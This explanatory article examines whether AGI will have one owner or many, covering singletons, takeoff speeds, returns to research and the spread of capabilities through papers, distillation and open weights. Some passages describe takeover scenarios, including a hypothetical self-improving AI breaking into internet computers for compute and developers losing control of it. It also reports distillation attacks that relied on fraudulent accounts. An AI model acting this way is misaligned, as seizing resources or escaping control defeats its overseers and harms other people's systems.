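# One AGI builder or many: how advanced AI might be owned, and what would follow

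## What it means for AGI to have one owner or many

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Several companies in the United States and China are trying to build it. People who expect them to succeed disagree about whether AGI would belong to one developer far ahead of the rest, to many firms and individuals, or to a government. Ownership would affect safety, political power, and how households earned an income once machines did most paid work.

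There is no agreed threshold for what counts as AGI, and "owner" can mean the company that trained a system, anyone with a copy of it, or whoever gives it orders and receives the proceeds.

### What counts as AGI

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) collects eight definitions of AGI. Language models drafted most of the report, which the research organisation RAND published, and the human authors checked and revised it. OpenAI's charter sets the bar at "most economically valuable work", which leaves open which tasks qualify. Surveys of AI researchers use "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. A stricter definition requires machines to match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Drawing on psychometrics, Dan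 Hendrycks and his co-authors divided general intelligence into ten domains, adapted standard human tests to each, and scored GPT-4 at 27 percent and GPT-5 at 57 percent.

Forecasts for AGI differ by decades depending on how it is defined. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation of labour. Loose definitions also make it easier to claim success. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said the model marked the beginning of the "AGI era", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). OpenAI's research page describes AGI as "a system that can solve human-level problems", without specifying how many problems it must solve or how reliably.

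Sarma and colleagues distinguish three moments: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; when people use it widely; and when it begins to change productivity, labour markets or relations between states. Between the first and second moments, one developer may hold AGI alone, even if it later has many owners.

### Unipolar, multipolar, singleton

An outcome is unipolar if one actor, human or AI, is so much more capable than all others that none of them can check it. It is multipolar if several actors hold advanced AI of comparable power and none can dictate to the rest.

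Writers differ on what they count when they call an outcome unipolar or multipolar. In *the polarity problem draft*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein count superintelligences, meaning AI systems far more capable than any human, regardless of who owns them. They also reserve "AGI" for systems that plan strategically and seek power, a narrower definition than any of the task-based ones. If a company lost control of two rival superintelligences, they would call the outcome multipolar. They would call it unipolar if a single superintelligence ruled the world, even if ten million shareholders owned the firm that built it.

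*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, as would a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that nothing else could thwart. Bostrom stresses that a singleton could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal state does. A world with many AIs could therefore still be a singleton. He also allows for a singleton that nobody sets up, in which all sufficiently advanced cultures converge on the same values.

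Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* adds the term "decisive strategic advantage". *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's 2014 chapter summary for a reading group, gives his definition as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The advantage is an ability, and using it may produce a singleton. The threshold changes over time. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let its holder dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also require much more than the power to destroy.

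The standard test case is the American nuclear monopoly after 1945. One reader of Grace's summary thought the United States could have dominated the world if it had bombed Soviet cities at once and kept building more bombs. Another doubted it, because the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942. Grace's reply bears more directly on ownership. The physicists who built the bomb did not command it, and she wrote that even if the country could have dominated the world this way, a small group involved in the project would have found it hard to do so.

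### Three questions about ownership

The same gap between building a thing and commanding it runs through every argument about AGI. "Who will own it?" contains at least three questions:

- Who first trains the system?
- Who can run it or copy it?
- Who decides what it does, and who receives the income?

Training is the long, expensive computation that sets a model's weights (also called parameters), the numbers that determine how it responds. Running the finished model takes far less hardware, and anyone who has the weights and a suitable machine can do it. Three cases show how the answers can differ.

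**A company trains a model and sells access to everyone.** OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 at $8 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $40 per million output tokens, according to FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026), a Japanese weekly digest. Customers send requests to OpenAI's machines and never hold the weights, so OpenAI can raise the price, refuse a request or close an account. The seller can also offer some customers a less restricted version. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) describes Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model. Anthropic sells Fable to the general public but supplies Mythos, which has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, only to organisations it has verified and to certain enterprise customers.

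Outside investors can share in the income from such a business. Anthropic listed on the stock market in the same month at $83 a share, and FORSMILE reports that the company also sold about $26 billion of shares privately to seven companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google. Google trains its own frontier models, so it now has a financial stake in a direct competitor.

Profit and control can also be separated. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a hypothetical AGI company with share classes that carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes per share but the same right to profit. If such a company had a million shares, with founders holding 1,000 in the top class and the public holding the rest in the lowest, the founders would receive 0.1% of the profits and cast just over half the votes.

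**Many companies could train models under one government's orders.** In one version of Bostrom's proposal, several AGI companies, open to shareholders around the world, operate under a host government's rules. That government could block a product, insist on vetting technical staff, and stop work on more advanced models until the companies met its standards. If it also told them what to build and for whom, it would be the only decision-maker, though shareholders might still collect the dividends. Someone who counted only the companies would call this world multipolar, however much control governments had taken.

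When a company trains a model and publishes the weights, anyone can download the model, run it and alter it. Developers often call such models "open source", but People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) explains that in AI the phrase mostly means open weights.

The Beijing company Moonshot AI unveiled its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 and stopped taking new subscriptions three days later because it had run short of computing capacity, according to Krywko's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026). It published the model's weights on 27 July, and Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) relays the company's statement that developers everywhere could download, run and adapt them. Moonshot had paid to train K3, but American hosting firms, including Fireworks AI, Together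 AI and Baseten, were soon offering it to their own customers, according to 字母榜's *中国开源模型三连击，梁文锋开最后一枪？* (2026).

"Anyone" needs qualifying, though. The successor model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is a file of about 1.56 terabytes and needs a server with about eight specialised Nvidia processors, according to *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?* (2026), an article on the Vietnamese business site CafeF. Very large operators must also make a separate deal with Moonshot, which lets it recover some of the income. The threshold is $20 million of revenue a year, according to one source that CafeF cites. Developers who publish weights also usually keep back the training data and methods, so a firm with a copy of K3.1 Pro can run and modify it but can't learn from it how to train a better model from scratch.

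### A few AGIs or a great many

"Multipolar" covers everything from two AGIs to billions, and a claim that holds at one end may fail at the other. Three or four rival AGIs can watch each other, bargain, and work out how each would respond to a threat, much like great powers or firms in an oligopoly. Game theory (the mathematics of strategic choice among a limited number of players) suits this situation well. In a population of millions, almost no single AGI can change the overall result by its own decision. Prices, laws and selection have more influence on the result, so economics and evolutionary theory become more useful than game theory.

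The number of AGI owners could affect how income is divided between workers and shareholders. *Superintelligence* describes a world with cheap machine substitutes for human workers, light regulation and strong property rights. According to *Superintelligence 17*, from the same reading group, wages there fall to about the price of the substitutes, perhaps below what a person needs to live, and capital earns all of the income. If each new AI can also draw on a common pool of resources, the number of AIs grows until the resources run out. This growth is fast because programs can copy themselves much faster than people can have children. The wage prediction depends on competition among suppliers of machine labour. Three AGI companies acting as a cartel could keep their prices up and limit the number of copies, which might protect some wages while giving their shareholders very large profits.

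Independent actors are hard to count because one trained model can run as a million copies at once. The copies amount to a single actor if they all follow one company's instructions, but not if the company sells them to customers with conflicting purposes. Grace notes that copies of an AI could together be far more capable than the rest of humanity and still hold no decisive advantage, since different parties might control them; she calls that the usual outcome for new technologies. But copies of one model share whatever dispositions its training produced. If those outweighed the various owners' instructions, the population could end up close to Bostrom's singleton by convergence, and the number of owners would be a poor guide to the number of independent actors.

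### Who trains frontier models in late 2026

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains models at or near the highest capability of the time. How many organisations qualify depends on how far behind the leader they are allowed to be, and on the measured lags between them. By a generous cutoff, these were the main ones in November 2026.

| Developer | Country | Recent model | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
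| OpenAI | United States | GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed |
| Google | United States | Gemini 4 series | Closed |
| Meta | United States | Muse Ember | Closed |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | Open |
| Zhipu | China | GLM 5.3 | Open |
| Baidu | China | ERNIE 5.5 Flash | Open |
| Tencent | China | Hy4 | Promised, without a date |
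| Alibaba | China | Qwen4-Max | Closed |

The entries for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba come from TecAdmin, and most of those for the other Chinese companies come from CafeF. Muse Ember appears in PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. A story in the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala, *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), counts Meta's launches that autumn as proprietary. xAI is a fifth American developer, and Sarma and colleagues listed its Grok 4.1 among the frontier releases of November 2025.

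Alibaba does not fit the common generalization that American companies keep their models' weights private and Chinese companies release them. In July it announced that it would publish the weights of Qwen3.8, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, Xinhua reported, but in November it sold Qwen4-Max only as a service. A developer can change its policy from one model to the next, but it cannot recall weights that others have already downloaded.

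Every name on the list is a company. Bostrom wrote in 2025 that, as far as the public knew, no national government or international body was running its own frontier project.

### Three positions

Forecasts of who will own AGI fall into three broad groups. They partly concern different questions, so more than one could be right. For example, a single company might train the best system while a government decides how to use it.

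- One developer will automate AI research first, pull away from its rivals and keep the lead for good.
- Advanced AI will spread to many owners, because rivals catch up and copies circulate faster than any leader can turn a head start into control.
- Governments will take control of AGI, because they will not leave a technology of such military and economic weight in private hands.

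## The case that one developer will gain a lasting lead

People who expect a single winner usually reason in four steps:

1. AI systems begin to do AI research.
2. Progress speeds up, because every improvement also makes the researchers better.
3. The first developer to reach this stage pulls further ahead of its rivals.
4. The lead becomes so large that its holder can stop anyone else from catching up.

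A critic can accept that automated research would be very fast and still doubt that it would give one developer a lasting lead. If five companies automated their research in the same week, they might all advance quickly together.

In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, proposed that a sufficiently advanced machine could build a smarter version of itself, which could build a smarter one still, until machines far exceeded human intelligence. He called this an intelligence explosion. In 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the explosion would happen inside a single project, which was his main contribution to the question of ownership. He returned to Good's thesis in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013).

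### Yudkowsky's local explosion

Yudkowsky made that argument in a series of blog posts against the economist Robin Hanson, published as the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is slang for extremely rapid self-improvement. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected something more like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with many people building on each other's inventions over decades.

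In *Hard Takeoff*, one of the 2008 posts, Yudkowsky compares two investors. One collects a fixed payment from a bond, so the total rises in a straight line (y = mt). The other spends each payment on more bonds, so the total grows in proportion to itself (dy/dt = my, which gives y = e^(mt)). Technological progress has been roughly exponential even though human brains have stayed much the same. Yudkowsky thought it would be very odd if the curve kept its shape once improving computers were doing the research. He argued that self-improvement would either slow to a stop or accelerate very quickly. A smooth climb at a pace people could follow would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he thought unlikely.

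Yudkowsky expected the sharpest jump when an AI understood AI research well enough to rewrite the field's standard textbook. Extra hardware might bring that moment forward. He imagined an AI on a thousand processors that needs fifty years to make the improvements it has already thought of. It then breaks into poorly defended computers across the internet, or rents more machines. Ten thousand times the computing power might make it only ten times faster at improving itself, but that would cut the fifty years to five, and every later improvement would also run on the larger stock of machines. He compared this to piling up uranium until a chain reaction can sustain itself.

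The gains would stay with one developer because a program can change its own code far more easily than it can sell the change to a program with a different design. AI projects in 2008 had incompatible designs and almost never imported what another project's system had learned. An AI would need to understand AI theory to translate improvements from one design to another, and Yudkowsky thought an intelligence explosion would already have begun by the time one could. He made an exception for AIs with the same architecture, which might, with some work, pass on what they had learned.

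That exception applies much more widely now than it did in 2008. Rival language models have broadly similar designs. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, American hosting firms could run the whole model. Companies can still keep a research method secret, but a competitor who learned it could probably use it.

Yudkowsky also said which outcomes would count against his view. He thought it possible, though unlikely, that programmers would push an AI fairly smoothly up to average human ability with little contribution from the AI itself. Language models have followed roughly that path so far. He ruled out the possibility that people would push an AI beyond the level of a very smart human and that it would then keep improving smoothly, with no intelligence explosion. Developers are now delegating enough research to their models that this second prediction can be properly tested.

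Yudkowsky's argument allows for a slower intelligence explosion than the word "foom" suggests. He wrote that it would still hold if the explosion took two years. Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after one year, the rest of the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but "hardly unheard-of".

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most stubbornly about diminishing returns. Hanson argued that people make the easiest improvements first, so each further improvement should be harder. Yudkowsky accepted that returns would diminish eventually but saw no reason for it to happen near the human level, since human thinking has so many visible flaws. He estimated that scientists spend so much time on red herrings and silly ideas that removing the waste would speed up the thinking part of research at least a thousandfold.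 Hanson replied that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car. He had the better argument, because a list of flaws does not show how hard they would be to fix.

In Yudkowsky's account, the winner is usually the AI rather than its developer. He expected the builders of the first self-improving system to understand it poorly and lose control of it, in which case their lead over other companies would not help them.

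### Bostrom on the leader's advantage

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes an AI's rate of improvement as the effort going into improving it ("optimization power") divided by the difficulty of improving it ("recalcitrance"). *Superintelligence 6*, from the reading group that Grace ran, lists his reasons for expecting effort to rise once AI reaches about human level. Success attracts investment, a project can buy far more hardware, and after a "crossover" point much of the effort comes from the AI itself. Bostrom also expected difficulty to fall. He concluded that a fast takeoff (days at most) or a medium one (months or years) was more likely than a slow one (decades).

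The leader's advantage depends on how the length of the takeoff, the period between human-level AI and superintelligence, compares with the gap between projects. Suppose the nearest rival is six months behind. If the takeoff lasts a week, the leader finishes before the rival starts. If it lasts thirty years, a six-month lead hardly matters, because the rival has decades to hire the leader's staff and study its products. If it lasts a year or two, the result depends on what each side does during that time.

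The crossover point also limits how early a leader can break away. Until then, as Grace observed, most of the improvement comes from outside the project, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving at a similar rate. A company whose models speed up its research by a third still depends mainly on people, and on published ideas and equipment that its rivals can also get.

If the winner had to outproduce everyone else, a decisive advantage would require an enormous gain in productivity. One estimate was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become 10,000 times as productive. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who took part in the same discussion, replied that even then the team would have only a modest fraction of world output, and that a thousandfold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. A company that started with $100 billion a year would need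 only a hundredfold gain to reach the same level, $10 trillion.

Christiano thought a sudden change in what resources were worth was a more realistic route. If the capacity to do AI research suddenly became the most valuable thing in the economy, a company's share of the world's resources might jump from 0.01% to 90%. The change would have to surprise people, because otherwise they would bid for the same resources in advance. Investors and governments have now been bidding for AI chips and researchers for several years, so the change would be much less of a surprise.

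An actor able to dominate might choose not to. Another reader in the group thought the United States would probably decline a gamble with even odds of world hegemony or destruction. An AI that was indifferent to risk might accept it.

### Returns to research

The dispute over diminishing returns is about whether ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. The return to research is the number of times software capability doubles each time research input doubles. Research input is all the effort spent on the problem so far, and software capability is how much useful work an AI can do on a fixed amount of hardware. If AI does all the research, doubling software capability is equivalent to doubling the number of researchers.

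If the return is two, doubling total research doubles software capability twice, so the AI workforce becomes four times as productive. The next doubling of total research requires twice as much work, but the more productive workforce finishes it in half the time. If the return is one half, software becomes only about 1.4 times as capable, so the next doubling takes about 1.4 times as long.

| Return to research | Software capability after research input doubles | Time for the next doubling of research input |
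|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times | Half as long |
| 1 | 2 times | The same |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 1.4 times as long |

If R is total research, S is software capability and r is the return, then S is proportional to R^r. Once AI supplies all the input, research accumulates at a rate proportional to S, so dR/dt is proportional to R^r. Growth is exponential when r equals one. When r is above one, each doubling arrives sooner than the last. When r is below one, progress continues, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

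The threshold of one matters only when AI does the research. A fixed staff of human researchers could have a return of two for years without runaway growth, because better software would not add researchers. If people still do part of the work, or experiments are a bottleneck, the return needed for growth to accelerate is higher than one.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed in 2008 about whether to treat research input as a single quantity. Hanson preferred models that add up all labour, whether it comes from more workers or faster ones. Yudkowsky objected that speed is worth more than numbers, since nine women can't produce a baby in one month. A hundred extra researchers may duplicate each other's work, while one researcher who thinks a hundred times faster can follow a long chain of ideas from start to finish. A developer with faster computers could choose whichever mix of speed and numbers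 worked best, though faster thinking wouldn't make a factory deliver chips any sooner.

### Two developers four months apart

Suppose two developers follow the same curve, but the follower starts four months later. Each starts from a capability of 1, and the first doubling takes four months. The table compares them 16 months after the leader starts, when the follower has had 12 months.

| Time for each doubling | Leader | Follower | Leader's advantage |
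|---|---|---|---|
| Always four months | 16 | 8 | 2 times |
| 20% less than the last | 148 | 17 | About 8.6 times |
| 20% more than the last | 9.3 | 6.0 | About 1.6 times |

With a constant doubling time, the leader has completed four doublings by month 16 and the follower three. If each doubling instead takes 20% less time than the last, they take 4 months, then 3.2, then 2.56, and so on, and n doublings take 20 × (1 − 0.8^n) months. The leader has then completed about 7.2 doublings by month 16 and the follower about 4.1. In the research formula, doubling times that shorten by 20% each time correspond to a return of about 1.5, and those that lengthen by 20% correspond to about 0.8.

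In every row the follower reaches the leader's level exactly four months later. The lead stays at four months even when the gap in capability grows, so a leader who wants to stop its rival has to act within that time. The first row also shows a weakness in Yudkowsky's comparison with bonds. Reinvested interest grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time, so two investors who start with the same sum four months apart keep the same ratio of wealth. The ratio widens only if the doubling time gets shorter.

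A constant doubling time can still produce a large gap between developers if it is short. If capability doubled every month, a developer four months behind would be one-sixteenth as capable as the leader. Forecasting a lasting lead therefore requires estimating the pace of progress as well as the length of the lag.

If each doubling takes less time than the last, the leader is more than 30 times as capable as the follower by month 18, and at month 20 the formula gives infinite capability. Some physical or practical limit would have to slow growth before then. If both developers faced the same limit, the follower would reach it four months after the leader, and the gap would close. Yudkowsky would answer that the limit may be so far above human ability that the leader has all the power it needs long before reaching it.

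The example also bears on Yudkowsky's claim that self-improvement must either fizzle or explode. One reader of *Hard Takeoff* objected that its equation has no line between fast and slow, since m can take any value. The return to research does have a threshold, at exactly one, but the effect of crossing it may be slow to appear. With a return of 1.1 and a first doubling of four months, the formula would take more than five years to reach infinity. A takeoff can therefore stay gradual for several years with any return fairly close to one, and doesn't need the finely tuned returns that Yudkowsky described.

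The example leaves out three things that could change the result:

- **Copying.** A follower that steals the leader's weights, hires its researchers or learns from its products can skip some of the doublings. Its lag then shrinks instead of staying at four months.
- **Shared hardware limits.** Both developers may depend on the same chip factories and power supplies. A shortage would slow both of them, although a leader who had bought up most of the supply could gain from it.
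- **Time to train a successor.** In the shortening case the seventh doubling takes about one month. A developer that needs several months to train each new model could not keep to that schedule, though it might improve the software around a finished model more quickly.

### An automated laboratory

Recent versions of the argument replace Yudkowsky's single machine with a large automated laboratory. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe an "intelligence recursion", in which a population of AIs designs the next generation without human help. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace, which together would equal the labour of a million researchers. They then discuss an overall gain of only tenfold, which leaves a great deal of room for bottlenecks but would still fit a decade of AI progress into a year. *Preparing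 for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the idea to technology in general and suggests that AI could drive a century of progress in a few years.

Hendrycks and colleagues think a recursion could give a state a "strategic monopoly", meaning complete dominance over its rivals, and that the first mover's advantage might last for years or indefinitely. This would not require an intelligence explosion, as long as the state kept advancing faster than everyone else. They nevertheless advise against trying, because they expect that a state that rushed into a recursion would lose control of its AI, and that rivals would sabotage the project before it finished.

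Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is more willing to seek the lead. In *The Free World Must Prevail* he predicts that superintelligence will bring a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. He also thinks a tight race is the most dangerous situation, so he values each month of lead for the safety it adds. He imagines the winner as a country and its allies, so the company that trained the system might have little say in how they used it.

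*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, describes month by month how a fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds AI agents mainly to speed up its own research. Early agents make its algorithmic progress 50% faster. Later ones make it about 50 times faster, though a shortage of computing power for experiments still limits progress. China steals the weights of one model and gathers its developers around a rival called DeepCent, but has fewer chips and remains behind.

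The scenario is useful because it gives dates and quantities for steps that Yudkowsky left vague, so a reader who doubts the result can look for the assumption responsible, such as the fiftyfold speed-up. But it is weaker evidence for a single winner than its reputation suggests, because in both endings the stronger American AI bargains with the Chinese one, which gets a share of the future despite being months behind.

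Kokotajlo (2019) had argued earlier, in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, that one project could win without a sudden jump. He drew on historical cases to answer people who thought gradual progress ruled this out. By "soft takeoff" he meant roughly an Industrial Revolution running 10 to 100 times faster. At that speed, a four-month lag would equal about three to 33 years of industrial progress, and armies decades apart in technology are very unequal. A few months later, he realised that one of his key arguments had an important flaw. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* restates the argument in a better form, explains what is wrong with it and revises his overall view.

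### The commercial route to a lasting lead

A developer might also keep its lead for ordinary business reasons. Training a frontier model is a large fixed cost that few organisations can afford. If a training run costs $10 billion, a company with 100 million customers has to recover $100 from each, while a company with 10 million has to recover $1,000. The larger company can charge less or spend more on its next model, and either choice may bring it more customers. Hendrycks and colleagues reported in 2025 that investment in AI training had doubled every year for nearly a decade, a pace that smaller companies could hardly match.

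The leader gains data and researchers as well as money. Customers' requests show a company where its model fails, which gives it material for training the next one. Researchers often prefer to work where they can run the largest experiments. Hanson called this pattern "cumulative advantage", meaning that earlier wins provide resources that make later wins more likely. Yudkowsky agreed that it mattered, and added that it also matters how quickly a competitor's output becomes its next input. An AI company that uses its own models for research turns output into input unusually directly.

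Hanson opened the debate with Yudkowsky by imagining UberTool Corp, a company that takes the loop to its limit with a set of tools that help improve each other. It sells a few minor patents but keeps its main improvements to itself, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance. Yudkowsky answered that the invention would have to be on the scale of animal or human brains, and that he would distrust an UberTool that talked about discounted cash flow.

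A real AI company would find it hard to follow UberTool's plan, because it needs income to pay for training. If it sells its best model, customers supply revenue and data, but rivals can study the model's answers and use it in their own research. If it keeps the model private, it protects its methods but has to find the money elsewhere. It could compromise by selling an older or restricted model and using the best one internally. Outsiders would then underestimate its lead, since they could measure only what was on sale.

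These commercial advantages make a small group of very large developers more likely, but they don't clearly favour a single developer. A follower with a rich parent company can lose money for years, and investors may prefer to back a second supplier rather than leave all the profits to the first. Shared ownership could widen or narrow the gap between competitors. Hanson expected firms that own large shares in each other to mind less when the other won, which lets the gap widen, but also to share more information, which helps the loser catch up. Google's stake in Anthropic is a partial example of such ownership.

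## The case that advanced AI will spread to many owners

People who expect many owners think the leading AI developer may reach each new capability first but will never get far enough ahead to stop others from following. Its lead keeps shrinking, they argue, because researchers read each other's papers and change jobs, a finished model is easy to copy, and training gets cheaper every year.

How a capability reaches a follower determines what the follower gains. It may learn ideas that it still has to turn into a working model, receive the finished weights, or get only access to a model that someone else runs.

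### Papers, people and rediscovery

In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the neural-network design behind most language models. OpenAI built its GPT models on it, and within a few years Google was trying to catch up with OpenAI. Published ideas spread as fast as people can read and test them, though a follower still needs chips, data and engineering skill to use them at full scale.

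A leader can block this channel by publishing less. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware and training method. In *AGI in a vulnerable world*, a short essay for the forecasting group AI Impacts, Bergal (2020) argued that a secretive company may find it harder to recruit machine-learning researchers, because they value openness. But a company can publish minor results to please its researchers and withhold the methods that matter commercially.

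People who change employers take unpublished know-how with them, such as which experiments failed and how to stop a large training run from breaking down. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and were selling a competing model about two years later. California, where both companies have their headquarters, does not enforce most contracts that bar people from joining a competitor. A developer can still limit the spread of know-how by dividing up the work so that few people know the whole method, or by paying those people enough to stay. Automation may slow the spread further, because if AI agents do most of the research, fewer people will understand it well enough to take it elsewhere.

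Secrecy does not stop a rival from having the same idea independently. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) points to the rival research programmes behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR and the structure of DNA. Rivals rediscover a method sooner when the next step is more obvious, and a public demonstration makes it more obvious by showing competitors which line of research to fund. Rediscovery may fail if nobody else had reason to look for the idea, or if only the leader can afford the experiments that lead to it.

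### Learning from a rival's answers

A follower can also train its own model on the outputs of the leader's. In this process, called distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a strong model, records the answers and trains a weaker model on them. The weaker model learns to imitate some of what the stronger one does, even though the follower doesn't have the stronger model's weights or training method. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

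In February 2026 Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. It reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of around 670 per account, which might look like an ordinary customer's use. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' outputs, according to Just Security, a law and policy publication. Both accusers compete with the companies they accuse, and the number of exchanges does not show how much the copied answers improved the rival models.

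A provider can limit distillation by closing suspicious accounts, capping the number of requests or refusing customers in certain countries. It could end distillation completely by keeping its best model private, but would then lose the income from selling it. A follower that relies on distillation also has to wait for the leader's next release before it can improve much further, and it needs its own research to get ahead.

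### Weights, stolen or published

Someone who steals a model's weights has the complete model. A file of 1.5 terabytes would take about 33 hours to copy over a connection of 100 megabits per second. In 2020 Bergal doubted that large developers could keep software secret from determined, well-funded actors, who might even extort information from researchers. A company can make theft harder by keeping the weights on fewer machines and capping the amount of data that leaves them. Theft also might add only one owner, because a government that stole a frontier model would have good reason to hide the fact.

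When a developer publishes a model's weights, thousands of people can have the model within days. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that publication also spreads the capacity to develop and govern AI, since communities in poorer regions can study and adapt a frontier model they could never have trained. The developer cannot undo the release. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which will stop casual users from finding the model, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that determined people can still get it from someone who saved a copy or posted it elsewhere. The same report estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones.

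*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) compares open weights with the drones used in Ukraine. Drones gave armies cheap reconnaissance and precision strikes, but the advantage of the side that had them first faded once both sides had them. Weights can spread further than drones because copying them costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place. The paper points out that publishing a model can narrow the gap between rich and poor actors while making all of them more capable. The gap may not close, though, because an organisation with a hundred times as many chips can run far more copies of the model.

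Spread through open weights also depends on a developer near the frontier choosing to publish them. If the Chinese companies that now publish theirs decided to sell only access, people would keep the weights they had already downloaded, but those models would gradually fall behind newer ones.

Customers who rent a model have even less security, because the host can cut them off or discontinue the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites these powers as reasons to keep the most capable models off public download, but they also leave any business built on a rented model dependent on the host. Renting could spread daily use of AGI to a billion people without spreading ownership beyond one company.

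Competition makes this dependence less dangerous. A customer who can quickly switch to a similar model has little to fear from any one supplier. Open weights help even people who never download them, because a provider that raises its price too far will lose customers to an older free model. Both protections would be weak if one company's model became far better than every alternative.

### The falling cost of a fixed capability

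Even if nobody published, stole or distilled anything, cheaper training would let more organisations reach a given level of capability. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) models two improvements that make training cheaper over time. Better hardware buys more computation per dollar, and better algorithms get more performance from each unit of computation.

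Pilz and colleagues describe an "access effect", in which a given level of performance costs less each year, so more organisations can afford it. They also describe a "performance effect", in which a given budget buys better performance each year, which helps the leader as well. Capabilities therefore spread while the biggest spender stays ahead.

By a rough estimate from their figures, the cost of training a model to a given level of performance fell three- to fourfold a year. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of about 3.8-fold a year. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a fall of 3.2-fold a year. Hardware performance per dollar doubled every two years while the computation needed for image recognition halved every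 nine months, and these two trends together give a similar fall of about 3.6-fold a year.

At that rate, a follower with a fixed budget would have to wait this long to match what the leader can do today:

| Follower's budget | Wait |
|---|---|
| Half of the leader's | About 6.5 months |
| A tenth | About 1.8 years |
| A hundredth | About 3.6 years |
| A thousandth | About 5.4 years |

These rates come from before 2023, and mostly from image recognition, so they may not hold for frontier language models. The table also compares the follower only with the leader's present level. If the leader doubles its spending every year while the follower's budget stays the same, the follower's lag grows by about 6.5 months each year.

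The table's figures also hold only if everyone gets the better algorithms. A leader could stop publishing its own, and a follower with no new algorithms would then gain only from cheaper hardware. If hardware performance per dollar doubles every two years, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget would lag by about 6.6 years instead of 1.8. The actual gap should fall between the two, because followers also do research. But much of the fall in a follower's costs comes from other people's discoveries, and it could lose access to some of them if leaders became more secretive.

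How much a lag matters depends on the task. Pilz and colleagues observe that performance on some tasks has a ceiling. Software has read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so the leader can barely outperform anyone else. In trading or litigation, where models may compete directly, a slightly better model might win most of the time. Ownership could then be broad for translation or bookkeeping and very concentrated for trading.

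### Hanson's case for broad progress

Robin Hanson replied to Yudkowsky that one project could leave the world behind only if it found an insight so powerful that its AI could then find more insights faster than all the other teams could while sharing their results. He thought such discoveries were very rare, because most of the value in technology comes from many small improvements, and an innovation with wide uses usually needs many supporting ones before it works well.

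Hanson also looked at earlier accelerations in growth: the arrival of humans, then farming, then industry. In his reading, the gains spread more equally each time, and each acceleration came mainly from better ways of sharing innovations. Yudkowsky objected in *Whence Your Abstractions?* that putting brains, farms, factories and self-improving AI in one category comes close to assuming the conclusion. Hanson later called the history a "useful, if weak" guide, and said he preferred concepts that economists had tested on real growth to ones invented for the occasion. Three events are a very small sample, and in the first, humans left the other apes far behind.

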